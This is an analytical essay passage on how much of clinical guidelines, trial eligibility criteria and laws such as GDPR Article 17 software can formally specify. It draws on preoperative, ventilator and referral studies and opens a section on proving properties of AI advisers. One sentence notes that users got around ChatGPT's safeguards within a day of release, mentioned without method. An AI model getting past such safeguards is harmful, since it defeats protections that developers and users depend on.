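| Guideline | Cases needing referral | Referral F1 | F1 if everyone is referred | Possible actions | Pathway F1 |
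|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 98 of 128 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 24 | 0.44 |
| Lower back pain | 99 of 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 91 of 96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 11 | 0.77 |

Deng and colleagues emphasize that the system never missed a patient who needed a referral, but this is less impressive because nearly all the patients needed one. Only the headache guideline had many patients who did not need a referral, and its reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system wrongly referred about 21 or 22 of those 30 patients. The pathway scores are more informative and much lower.

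Some of the differences between guidelines seem to come from the type of evidence they use. Many decisions about prostate cancer depend on whether a blood test result is above a threshold. Headache notes contain phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", and the system often made a referral despite them. For back pain, the system sometimes confused a first episode within the past 12 weeks with pain that had failed to improve after one to six weeks. A doctor can usually distinguish the two by reading a single note.

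GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably read such notes better. But the test was easy in one respect, because another language model had written the notes from the same decision trees. If a tree misrepresented its guideline, the notes and the expected answers would contain the same mistake. Real notes are messier and often incomplete. The software logs every question and answer, so a clinician who disagrees with a referral can find the answer that led to it.

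## Does strict guideline-following software decide as an expert would?

Software that strictly followed guidelines disagreed with an expert about a third of the time when a German hospital tested it on patients awaiting surgery. In intensive care, however, doctors and nurses have followed about nine in ten computer-generated instructions for adjusting a ventilator. The ventilator software had a much narrower task, and most of its inputs were measurements.

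### Clearing patients for surgery

Before a planned operation, an anesthetist either clears the patient or orders further examinations, such as a heart ultrasound. Kagerbauer, Wißler and colleagues (2024) compared software with doctors on this decision in *Implementation of a software-based decision support tool for guideline-appropriate preoperative evaluation*. Their 204 patients at a university hospital in Munich had a median age of 73, and all were seriously ill.

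Two anesthetists examined each patient separately, in random order. One was the doctor on duty, usually a trainee who could consult a senior colleague. The other used software containing recommendations from three sets of European and German guidelines, and had to follow every recommendation. An expert, a specialist who had studied the guidelines thoroughly, then read both sets of results without knowing which was which, and decided whether the guidelines justified clearing the patient.

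The developers had broken the recommendations into yes-or-no decision trees and combinations of "and" and "or". The software accepted only numbers or choices from a list as answers. Where the guidelines disagreed, three experts settled on a rule.

The software cleared 18.1 percent of the patients, the duty doctors 74.0 percent and the expert 47.5 percent. The table compares the decisions.

| | Software | Duty doctors |
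|---|---|---|
| Cleared, and the expert agreed | 33 | 91 |
| Not cleared, and the expert agreed | 103 | 47 |
| Cleared, but the expert wanted more examinations | 4 | 60 |
| Not cleared, but the expert would have cleared | 64 | 6 |
| Total agreement with the expert | 136 (66.7%) | 138 (67.6%) |

The software and the doctors agreed with the expert almost equally often but made opposite errors. The software wrongly withheld clearance from 31.4 percent of the patients, while the doctors cleared 29.4 percent who, according to the expert, needed another examination first. The agreement rate treats these errors as equal, but a missed heart problem and a delayed cancer operation harm patients in different ways.

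Kagerbauer and colleagues print a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 for the software and 0.31 for the doctors. Their own counts give the reverse.

```
Software:  chance agreement = (37 × 97 + 167 × 107) / 204² = 0.516
           kappa = (0.667 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.31

Doctors:   chance agreement = (151 × 97 + 53 × 107) / 204² = 0.488
           kappa = (0.676 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) = 0.37
```

Somebody probably swapped the two figures. This hardly affects the study's conclusion, because the difference between them was far from statistically significant.

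A bigger problem is that the software was compared with only one expert, who worked at the same hospital as the duty doctors and did not see any of the patients. Other experts might have decided differently, and since none reviewed the cases, nobody can tell how many of the software's 64 refusals were errors and how many reflected this expert's own tolerance for risk. Kagerbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the software may have identified risks the expert missed.

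### Why the software was so cautious

The guidelines grade each recommendation by its strength and by the quality of the evidence behind it. For the 204 patients, 1,193 recommendations for further examinations applied, or about six each. Of these, 82.2 percent were weak, 16.0 percent were strong but based on low-quality evidence, and the remaining 21 were strong and based on better evidence.

The anesthetist with the software had to follow all 1,193 recommendations, so the study in effect turned advice into requirements. One of the coders of the Australian copyright statute similarly took considerations for a court to weigh and recorded them as ordinary conditions. The software and the expert agreed almost completely on the strong recommendations, and the expert thought only six of the 212 did not apply.

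A programmer could easily make only the strong recommendations binding. Nearly a third of the patients had no strong recommendations, so software written this way might have cleared many more people. But someone would still have to decide when to follow a weak recommendation, and the guidelines leave that to the doctor.

The software was also sometimes not cautious enough. In about 20 percent of patients, it did not request laboratory tests that the expert wanted before major abdominal surgery with a risk of heavy bleeding. The guidelines did not cover some of these tests, such as a glucose test before an operation on the pancreas, so making the software more or less strict would not make it request them.

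Sometimes the guidelines conflicted. Before a medium-risk operation on a patient with heart failure, the European cardiology guideline recommended a heart scan or a particular blood test. The German guideline recommended the scan only if the heart failure was getting worse or the patient had new, unexplained breathlessness, so a doctor could not follow both for a patient whose heart failure was stable.

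The study was too small to show whether strictness saves lives. Five patients died in the hospital, and the software had cleared none of them, whereas the expert and the duty doctors had each cleared two. But the software cleared only 37 patients, and if it had picked them at random, there would have been about a 36 percent chance that none of the five was among them.

### Instructions for a ventilator

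A different kind of medical software comes from LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. In the 1980s the lung specialist Alan Morris and colleagues were planning a trial of a new treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. They worried that staff might pay more attention to patients on the new treatment, so they wrote detailed rules to give both groups equally intensive care.

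The result was an explicit protocol, which *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* defines as one detailed enough that different clinicians would carry it out the same way. *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) describes how it worked.

1. A new measurement of the oxygen in the patient's blood starts the program.
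2. The program combines the measurement with other data on record, such as the current ventilator settings.
3. A screen at the bedside shows one instruction. It might be to raise the oxygen in the patient's air supply from 50 to 60 percent, or to change nothing and wait.
4. The staff carry out the instruction or override it, and the next measurement starts the program again.

The rules filled 25 pages of flow diagrams and 12,000 lines of code. Henderson and colleagues write that the main difficulty was getting physicians to agree on them, because each had to give up a personal style of treatment.

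Between 1987 and 1991 the program issued 21,347 instructions for 80 patients, and the staff followed 89.7 percent of them. The rate was 64 percent for the first eight patients, when the software still had many errors, and 92.3 percent for the rest. The staff could override an instruction if the protocol didn't cover the problem, the patient needed immediate treatment, or they had a medical reason to challenge it. When physicians challenged the logic, the whole team discussed it.

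The researchers called an instruction "correct" if it matched the paper flow diagrams. In a group of 12 patients, the staff followed 97.5 percent of the correct instructions but only 27.3 percent of the incorrect ones, so they were not simply obeying the screen. Like verification, this definition of "correct" compares the program with its specification, and it leaves open whether the diagrams described good treatment.

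After the first eight patients, software errors caused 11 percent of the incorrect instructions, while late, missing or unrepresentative data caused 58 percent. If a therapist changed a ventilator setting but had not yet recorded it, the program used the old value. An accurate measurement could also be unrepresentative, because turning a patient over can briefly lower the oxygen in their blood. The staff learned to ignore an instruction based on such a reading and run the program again once the patient was stable.

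The protocol also contained at least one input judgment. One step was the question "Is paralysis needed?", meaning whether to give the patient drugs that stop the muscles from moving. The team had not defined how to answer it, so a clinician had to decide.

### What the ventilator trials found

Instructions that clinicians follow do not necessarily help patients. Henderson and colleagues mention that 39 percent of the patients in the Salt Lake City trial survived, compared with 9 percent of earlier patients. Such comparisons with the past are unreliable because other parts of the patients' care may also have changed.

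Randomized trials have produced more modest results. *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (East, Heermann and colleagues, 1999) reports a test of the protocols on 200 patients at ten American medical centers. Staff followed 94 percent of 38,546 instructions, which suggests that the rules worked well outside the hospital where they were written. Patients under the protocol had less organ dysfunction and less lung injury from overstretching, but were not significantly more likely to survive.

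Some newer ventilators adjust their own settings instead of instructing a clinician. Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 trials of such systems, with 5,052 participants, in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*. They concluded that automation probably shortens time on a ventilator by about 24 percent and makes little or no difference to mortality.

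A large trial published after that review found no such time saving. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) analyzed 1,201 adults in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Over 28 days, the median number of days alive and off the ventilator was 16.7 with automation and 16.3 without it, not a significant difference. But the automated system scored higher on ventilation quality.

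One possible explanation is that the clinicians in the comparison group also followed standardized protocols, whereas many of the earlier trials compared automation with less structured care. If so, much of the benefit may come from having explicit rules, and a computer may add less when people already apply them well.

### Why ventilation suits explicit rules

Most of the ventilator program's inputs were numerical measurements from a machine or a laboratory. For each setting, the program had only three options, which were to raise it, lower it or wait. Feedback also came quickly, so if the program made the mistake of raising the air pressure by a small step, the next blood measurement could reveal this in time to reverse the change.

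Clearing a patient for surgery lacks most of these advantages. The anesthetist has to combine the patient's illnesses, medicines and test results with the risks of a particular operation. The decision can't be reversed once the operation has begun, and a death weeks later may have nothing to do with it.

Even a narrow task involves some vague terms that people must define. Morris's group later wrote a protocol for controlling blood glucose with insulin, which Blagev, Hirshberg and colleagues (2012) describe in *The evolution of eProtocols that enable reproducible clinical research and care methods*. Some clinicians worried that glucose might fall "too rapidly", so the group agreed on which rates of change would count as too fast. Where research did not support any particular rule, the group kept talking until it agreed on a reasonable strategy. Those rules recorded a consensus among clinicians,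 which later evidence could show to be wrong.

Blagev and colleagues also had a better way to compare software with experts. They gave cases to six experienced intensive-care doctors and checked whether the program's instructions fell within the range of the doctors' answers. Most did, and the group learned from those that didn't. A range allows for reasonable disagreement between experts, which the Munich study could not measure because it had only one expert.

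At LDS Hospital, clinicians accepted about 94 percent of the insulin recommendations. When they declined one, they gave a reason, which the group used to improve the rules. Acceptance was lower in *Real-Time Effort Driven Ventilator Management* (2020), a pilot study of 32 children. Clinicians accepted just over 75 percent of recommendations from software that also tried to keep each child's own breathing effort within a healthy range.

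The ventilator protocols later became part of routine care at Intermountain Healthcare, which owns LDS Hospital. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes a system in which the software proposes a change and a clinician, usually a respiratory therapist, makes the final decision.

### Good reasons to depart from a guideline

A doctor who departs from a guideline may have forgotten it, or may know something the software doesn't take into account. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2013) describes a planned trial among Dutch family doctors to tell these cases apart. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants reduce this risk more than antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin do, but they make bleeding more likely.

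The team encoded the Dutch guideline of the time, which used a score called CHADS2. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

```
IF    the patient has a reason to avoid anticoagulants
THEN  recommend an antiplatelet drug
ELSE IF  the score is 2 or more
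THEN  recommend an anticoagulant
ELSE  recommend an antiplatelet drug
```

For example, a 74-year-old whose only other risk factor is high blood pressure has a score of 1, so the program recommends an antiplatelet drug. On the patient's 75th birthday, the score rises to 2 and the recommendation changes. A busy doctor could easily overlook this. Doctors followed the guideline for only about half of patients, and Arts and colleagues expected such oversights to explain much of the failure to follow it.

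Some of the rule's conditions did not match the medical records. Bleeding at the back of the eye had no code, so the software could not search for it and the team had to change the rule. The guideline also gave no cut-offs for severe kidney failure and liver failure, so the team had to choose them. Recorded diagnoses of stroke were often incomplete or inaccurate, so the software prompted the doctor to enter whether the stroke had been a bleed or a blockage.

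In one arm of the planned trial, doctors would have to give a reason for ignoring a recommendation, and an independent committee would judge whether the reason was legitimate. Arts and colleagues expected valid reasons to include the patient's preference, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and circumstances such as a specialist's prescription. The table combines these with reasons from the surgery and ventilator studies, and some of the examples are invented.

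| Reason to depart | Example | What a programmer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's preference | A patient fears a bleed more than a stroke | Add a field for the patient's choice |
| Uncertain diagnosis | The doctor doubts that the irregular heartbeat is atrial fibrillation | Add "uncertain" as a value, with its own recommendation |
| Another doctor's decision | A specialist chose the current drug | Check who prescribed it |
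| Other illnesses | A patient needs both a heart stent and cancer surgery | Encode an order of treatment if specialists agree on one |
| Aim of treatment | A dying patient would gain nothing from another scan | Add the aim of treatment as an input |
| Facts missing from the record | Nobody has entered the new ventilator setting | Leave the rule alone and correct the record |
| Emergency | The patient needs treatment before the program can run | Let staff suspend the protocol |

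A programmer can turn many of these departures into written exceptions once somebody has described them. But most of the new conditions require a person to judge what to enter. For example, a field for the patient's preference is useful only if a doctor has explained the risks well enough for the patient to have an informed preference.

Arts and colleagues argue that a reason to avoid anticoagulants can never justify ignoring the software, because the software already checks for such reasons. If it misses one, they say, the doctor should update the record. Updating the record works for a diagnosis with a code, but not for the bleeding in the eye, which a doctor could see and describe in a note but not enter in a form the program recognized.

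Software can also record a departure from a protocol when clinicians followed it. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* examined a protocol for taking patients off ventilators. The hospital's record system represented the steps so rigidly that clinicians who had complied had to do extra work to get credit for it. Low compliance figures may therefore partly reflect how the system encodes the protocol.

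### Formulas that predict better than clinicians

If experts disagree and doctors overlook things, a formula might do better. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. Clinical prediction relies on a professional weighing the information informally, while statistical prediction uses a formula to combine it, for instance by adding up points for age and previous illnesses.

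Meehl found that formulas usually predicted at least as well as clinicians, and later research has supported this. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that formal methods almost always equaled or outperformed informal judgment. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5 percent of those studies.

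The average advantage of formulas over experts is fairly small. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues estimated that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies they reviewed, depending on the analysis. In many of the other studies, the two methods performed about equally. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports the average advantage in the same review as 0.12 standard deviations. But formulas are also inexpensive and always give the same answer for the same inputs, which is a reason to use them even when they are only as accurate as experts.

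Some tasks leave more room to improve on doctors' judgment. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* notes that doctors' estimates of how long patients with incurable cancer will live are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic.

Even with a formula, somebody has to decide what to measure. Several researchers recommend that people choose the relevant variables and a model combine them. With the ventilator protocols, clinicians similarly chose the measurements and rules, and a program applied them around the clock.

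Meehl also described an exception, now called the broken-leg problem. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Such facts are too rare and varied for a formula to include them all, and they are the sort of reason a doctor or judge has for departing from a rule.

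Clinicians who are free to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions, though, and their changes usually make its predictions less accurate. The staff at LDS Hospital did much better. In the group of 12 patients, they declined 277 ventilator instructions, 218 of which the paper protocol would not have given. They could often see a specific fact that the program lacked, such as an unrecorded setting. Such an override is easier to defend than one based on a general feeling that the patient is different, and software can prompt staff to enter the missing fact.

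### Accurate predictions and good care

Meehl's finding strongly supports using computation in medicine, but it is not a specification of good care. The studies measured how often predictions came true and did not establish which decision is right for each patient. A formula can predict better than clinicians and still be wrong about many people.

A prediction also does not determine what decision to make. A programmer could write the rule "operate if the patient's estimated risk of dying after the operation is below 10 percent" and prove that the software follows it. But the data used to estimate the risk would not show that 10 percent is the right limit. The right limit depends on what the operation could achieve and how much risk the patient is willing to accept.

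The same gap exists in law. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole decisions in Pennsylvania. A formula might predict reoffending more accurately than a parole board, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison.

Researchers can also fit a formula to an expert's past decisions, a technique called bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* compares the accuracy of such formulas with that of the people they imitate. The formula applies the expert's usual weights consistently, even when a person would be tired or distracted. A hospital could fit a formula to the Munich expert's decisions, and the software might agree with the expert far more often than the strict version did. It would also reproduce any of the expert's systematic mistakes, just as a network trained on specialists'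 frailty labels would reproduce the specialists' mistakes.

Somebody also has to choose the outcome that a formula predicts. One of the two patients who died after the Munich expert cleared them was receiving comfort care, and the operation was meant to relieve symptoms. A formula designed only to prevent deaths in the hospital would classify that clearance as a mistake, even if the operation gave the patient the relief they wanted.

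## What share of rules and decisions can be specified?

The share depends on whether one counts the conditions or recommendations in a text, the cases that the text decides, or the steps within a single decision. The same rule can score high on one count and low on another.

A hypothetical unemployment benefit has ten conditions. Nine are exact, such as being over 18 and having worked at least 26 weeks in the past year. The tenth requires anyone who applies more than 30 days after losing their job to have "good cause" for the delay. Each year, 10,000 people apply, 600 of them late, and 100 applicants go to court, 90 of them over good cause.

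| What one counts | Exact | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the rule | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Applications that don't depend on good cause | 9,400 of 10,000 | 94% |
| Court cases that don't depend on good cause | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Steps that the program performs in a late application | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The last row divides a decision into five steps, from choosing the rule to deciding whether to depart from it. In a late application, the program performs only one of the five steps, deriving the consequence. If the application is on time, official records can also supply the facts, which raises the share to two of five.

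A program can also decide most cases under a rule that has few exact conditions. If a grant has one strict deadline and nine vague requirements, only 10 percent of its conditions are exact. But if 80 percent of applicants miss the deadline, a program can correctly reject that 80 percent.

### Clinical recommendations

Published counts of clinical recommendations use different units. Hussain, Michel and Shiffman (2009), in *The Yale Guideline Recommendation Corpus*, collected 1,275 recommendations from an American guideline database to study how developers write them. In 310 of 982 guidelines (31.6 percent), they could not reliably tell which statements were recommendations. That percentage measures whether a reader can find the rule, which has to happen before formalizing it. They also found that many recommendations were not executable as written, and that 52.7 percent did not indicate their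 strength. Without that, a programmer cannot tell whether to treat a recommendation as binding or as advice.

Later studies have judged clarity more directly. *Analysis of the Status and Trends of Chinese Clinical Practice Guideline Development* found clear, precise and actionable recommendations in 753 (28.4 percent) of the guidelines from 2010 to 2020. It assessed whole guidelines, so it does not give the share of individual recommendations that were clear.

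*Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* scored eight recommendations with GLIA, the checklist used to test whether a recommendation makes clear when to act and what to do. Only three passed both tests, but seven passed the separate test of computability. Reporting only the computability score would make these recommendations look much readier for software than they are.

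Guidelines can avoid vague wording. *The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology guideline*, an appraisal of advice on endometriosis, found only two recommendations with a vaguely defined condition, one of which used the phrase "depending on the severity of the disease". Clear wording helps doctors as well as programmers. A study cited in *Developing clinical practice guidelines* found that Dutch family doctors followed clear recommendations 67 percent of the time and vague ones 35 percent of the time.

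In the 2025 study *A CDE-based data structure for radiotherapeutic decision-making in breast cancer*, two researchers tried to express the decision criteria from six American guidelines in a standard data structure. They succeeded for 151 of 216 criteria (70 percent), but could fully express only 52 of the 90 recommendations that contained such criteria (58 percent).

The share of recommendations that can be fully expressed is lower than the share of criteria, because one inexpressible criterion makes a recommendation incomplete. If each criterion independently had a probability *p* of being expressible, a recommendation with *k* criteria would be fully expressible with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.7, that is 49 percent for two criteria and 17 percent for five. Real criteria are not independent, because the difficult ones often occur together, but long recommendations will usually be harder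 to express fully than short ones.

### Trial eligibility criteria

Clinical trials publish the criteria that participants must meet, and researchers have often counted how many of these a computer can check. In *Analysis of Eligibility Criteria Complexity in Clinical Trials*, Ross, Tu and colleagues (2010) examined 1,000 criteria drawn at random from an American trial registry. They set aside 68 that were incomplete, excluded nobody or otherwise made no sense.

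Of the remaining 932 criteria, 85 percent were "complex". This does not mean that nobody could formalize them. "Over 18 and not pregnant" counts as complex because it contains "and", although a program can check it easily. Other figures in the study say more about specifiability:

- 19 percent required clinical judgment, for example about whether an illness would stop someone from complying with the study.
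- 24 percent depended on other information about the trial. "No evidence of metastases", for instance, did not specify the original cancer.
- 40 percent involved time, and most of these used loose terms such as "prior" or "current".

These groups overlap, so their percentages cannot be added. The 19 percent figure is the closest to a count of open conditions. But one person classified all the criteria by hand, and the registry's versions of the criteria may be simpler than those in the full trial protocols.

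Newer studies usually test whether a particular database contains the necessary facts. *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data* tried to apply the 36 criteria of an Alzheimer's trial to patient records in Florida. Eighteen were fully computable, seven partly and eleven not at all. Some of the others required data missing from the records, such as a brain scan, and some required judgments, such as whether a patient was willing to meet the study's requirements. The researchers assumed that every patient met the criteria that could not be computed. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a hospital that did the same when enrolling patients could endanger them.

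In *Leveraging the EHR4CR platform to support patient inclusion in academic studies*, 36 of 67 criteria, or 54 percent, needed no more changes after researchers put them into a standard form. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, from 2025, used models to turn criteria into database queries. The seven trials it tested had an average of 14.7 criteria, and 11.7 remained after the software removed those that the database format could not express. That is about 80 percent, but even when the format can express a criterion, the database may have no data on it for a given patient.

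The share falls sharply when a trial counts only if all its important criteria are available. *Supplementing Single‐Arm Trials with External Control Arms* (2025) found that German health records could reproduce the criteria of 35 of 379 cancer trials, or 9.2 percent. Linking four types of data would raise the share to 18.4 percent.

With better data, researchers can reproduce many more trial criteria without changing the wording. In a 2026 review, *Target trial emulation in oncology*, studies that used registries or linked databases reproduced a median of 62 percent of trial criteria, compared with 20 percent for studies that relied only on insurance claims and health records. The studies imitated different trials, which may explain part of the gap. According to *Reusing data from HL7 CDA-based shared EHR systems for clinical trial conduct*, Austria's shared health record can store close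 to 90 percent of the data elements on a standard list for trials, and about three quarters in structured form, but doctors may not have entered the data.

The number of conditions in a clinical trial's eligibility criteria depends on how one divides the text. The three trials in *Computational Framework for Structuring and Analyzing Clinical Trial Criteria* each had 8 to 39 criteria, but 22 to 159 variables. In *Clinical trial recruiters' experiences working with trial eligibility criteria*, a British survey of 823 recruiters, 79 percent reported problems with the criteria in some of their trials. The most common complaint was unclear meaning.

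### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to draft new laws, as far as possible, so that authorities can administer them digitally. A government secretariat reviews bills against seven principles, one of which is that a law should allow automatic processing, using objective criteria where a case does not need professional judgment.

The Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) reports that the share of reviewed bills meeting this principle rose from 9 percent in the 2018–19 parliamentary session to 31 percent in the next. These figures don't measure how much of Danish law a computer can apply, because the secretariat mainly reviews bills that would change how public authorities work, and it considered automatic processing relevant to only 52 percent of the bills it reviewed in 2019–20. Each bill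 also counts equally, whether it is a small amendment or a major tax reform.

The share of bills that would change authorities' work is uncertain. The agency's annual report, *Ensuring that legislation is digital-ready* (2020), gives 118 of 222 bills for 2018–19, or just over half, while the later evaluation gives 34 percent for the same session. For 2021–22, the agency's *Årsrapport 2022* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2022) gives 76 of 237, or 32 percent. It attributes part of the fall from the previous year to earlier discussions with ministries, which made some formal reviews unnecessary.

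The share looks very different if we count cases. In 2020 Denmark decided to pay 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits that April. That single criterion let the state pay about 2.2 million people automatically, and anyone the registers had missed could apply. The payments took eight days, according to *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), the agency's latest review.

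Legislators can also make a rule more exact by changing it. Danish cities use cameras to enforce limits on polluting vehicles, but a license plate does not identify the driver, so Parliament made the vehicle's owner responsible unless the driver accepts responsibility. Danish authorities also used to decide individually what information they needed before excusing someone from an online form. Since 2023, people exempt from official digital mail can be excused on that basis alone.

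Such changes have a drawback if the old rule left room for an important consideration. The Agency for Digital Government's *What is digital-ready legislation?* gives the best interests of the child as an example of a consideration that can justify departing from the principles. Gøtze (2024) warns that the policy may harm legal certainty and the rule of law, and calls for a fair balance between discretionary rules and closed, objective ones.

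The policy has mostly affected new laws. Olsen reports in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone* that more than 1,200 drafts had been screened by early 2024. The 2025 review found that ministries adopted about 80 percent of the secretariat's recommendations, but that no ministry was systematically revising older legislation. It also reports that the European Commission decided to check all its new legislative proposals for digital readiness from 2025.

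### Counting Article 17 and NG12

Counting the rules in two short public texts shows how much the share that can be specified depends on how the rules are classified. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The 2015 version of NG12, NICE's guideline on recognizing and referring suspected cancer, has three recommendations on lung cancer referrals and urgent chest X-rays.

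For this count, a condition is a phrase that can be true or false in a given case and affects whether the duty or recommendation applies. Repeated conditions count once, and terms that define the scope of the whole text, such as "personal data", do not count.

- A condition is *exact* if a number, a date or a formal act settles it and the decision-maker normally has that fact on record.
- It is *exact once data exist* if somebody first has to ask, examine, measure or look something up, but then needs little further interpretation.
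- It is *open* if somebody has to judge necessity, weight, lawfulness, duration or resemblance without a precise test in the text.

| | Article 17 | NG12 on lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | **3:** the person withdraws consent; objects because of their particular situation; objects to direct marketing | **1:** aged 40 or over |
| Exact once data exist | **5:** processing is based on consent; a law requires erasure; a law requires keeping the data; data collected through an online service offered to a child; data made public | **12:** coughing up blood; cough; fatigue; shortness of breath; chest pain; weight loss; appetite loss; symptoms are "unexplained"; ever smoked; finger clubbing; swollen lymph nodes above the collarbone; high platelet count |
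| Open | **10:** data no longer necessary; no other legal ground; no overriding legitimate grounds; unlawful processing; processing necessary for free expression, for a public task, for public health, for research or archiving, or for legal claims; erasure would seriously impair the research or archiving | **4:** X-ray findings that suggest lung cancer; persistent or recurrent chest infection; persistent swollen lymph nodes in the neck; chest signs consistent with lung cancer |

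By this count, 8 of 18 conditions in Article 17 (44 percent) are exact or can become exact, compared with 13 of 17 (76 percent) in NG12. These shares are illustrative, since another reader could reasonably sort some conditions differently. NG12 defines "unexplained" as not having led to a diagnosis after an initial assessment. A program can look up whether there is a diagnosis, but a doctor had to decide whether to make one. NG12 also gives no amounts for fatigue or weight loss. If "unexplained", fatigue and weight loss all count as open, NG12's share falls to 59 percent. The two conditions in Article 17 about other laws could also count as open, because those laws may contain vague terms, and Article 17's share would then fall to 33 percent.

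Several people could test the rule by sorting the conditions independently and comparing their results. In *Classifying Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria to Facilitate Phased Cohort Identification* (Wang, Lancaster and colleagues, 2017), six reviewers sorted 292 trial criteria by how hard each would be to query in a database, and they agreed closely.

Counting whole recommendations lowers NG12's score further. Only one of the three, on combinations of symptoms and smoking, has no open condition, and even that one depends on the word "unexplained". The count also leaves out the required actions, which can be open too. One recommendation is to "consider" an urgent X-ray, so doctors still decide even when every condition holds. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay".

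The share that can be specified may be much higher for cases under Article 17 than for its rules. If a customer objects to a shop's advertising and asks it to delete their email address, one exact condition usually settles the matter. But if a politician asks a newspaper to delete an old article, the request raises the question of free expression. We can't tell from the wording of Article 17 how common each type of request is.

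### Which cases get counted

People seldom go to court over whether someone is 17 or 18, so litigated cases contain an unusually large share of disputes over open terms. In the benefit example, 15 percent of late applications reach court, compared with about 0.1 percent of the others. Exact conditions settle 94 percent of the applications in the agency's files but only 10 percent of those that reach court, so a researcher who read only judgments would underestimate how often exact conditions settle a case.

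Pilot projects have the opposite bias, because their developers tend to choose texts they expect to formalize successfully. The projects on tax forms and Article 6 are examples. If Surden is right about how much determinacy varies, their success is weak evidence that the law on negligence or child custody can be formalized.

A random sample of ordinary decisions would avoid both biases. For each decision, researchers could record which conditions mattered and which of those required judgment. They would still have to decide how to weight the cases, since a simple count treats a payment of 1,000 kroner the same as an order to take a child into care.

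### Estimates by task

The table gives rough estimates of how much a formal specification can settle, assuming the necessary data are available except where noted. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence listed, not statistical confidence intervals.

| Task | Unit | Estimate | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a flat benefit from public registers | Cases | Nearly all | Denmark's automatic payments to 2.2 million people | High |
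| Calculating a simple tax return | Cases | Over 90% | Programs that matched every test return | High |
| Adjusting a ventilator under a protocol | Instructions | About 90% | Staff at ten centers followed 94% | Medium |
| Deriving an Article 6 verdict from agreed factors | Cases | Over 90% | 29 of 30 judgments matched | Medium |
| Applying a specialist clinical guideline | Recommendations | 50–75% | 52 of 90 on radiotherapy; 14 of 19 reasons to withhold stroke treatment | Medium |
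| Checking trial eligibility | Criteria | 50–80% | Three studies with 50%, 54% and 80% | Medium |
| Checking trial eligibility with existing German data | Whole trials | 10–20% | 9.2% with health records, 18.4% with linked data | Medium |
| Clearing a seriously ill patient for surgery | Cases | One to two thirds | Strict software agreed with one expert in 67% | Low |
| Deciding an erasure request | Conditions | 30–45% | The count of Article 17 | Low |
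| Judging whether a delay is reasonable or a patient frail | Cases | Only clear cases | Raters often disagree on such terms | Medium |
| Departing from a rule for an unlisted reason | Cases | None in advance | Nobody has written the reason down | High |

The estimate for surgery is especially uncertain because agreement with an expert does not show that the guidelines specified the right decision. In *Anaesthesiologists' guideline adherence in pre-operative evaluation* (2024), anesthetists followed 47 percent of 9,743 recommendations that software derived from guidelines. They followed 86.1 percent of those for cardiac stress imaging and 7.3 percent of those for ultrasound scans of the neck arteries. These rates don't distinguish justified departures from oversights.

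Language models could raise the figures for trials and guidelines by finding facts in free text. For example, a model might find "quit smoking in 2009" in a doctor's letter and fill in an empty field for smoking history. The program could then check the condition "ever smoked" for many more patients, but its answer would depend on whether the model had read the letter correctly.

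## What can be proved about an AI system that gives legal or medical advice?

Engineers can prove that an AI adviser keeps to a dose limit, never recommends two drugs listed as conflicting, counts a deadline correctly, and refers a case to a person when data are missing. They cannot yet prove that its advice is sound or that a treatment is proportionate, because nobody has stated either property in a formal language. Proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, so good specifications are now scarcer than proofs.

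### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an ambitious three-part plan for proofs about AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in a system whose failures could be catastrophic, because a user or an attacker may find a failure that the testers missed. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

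- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, such as what a dose does to a patient's kidneys.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

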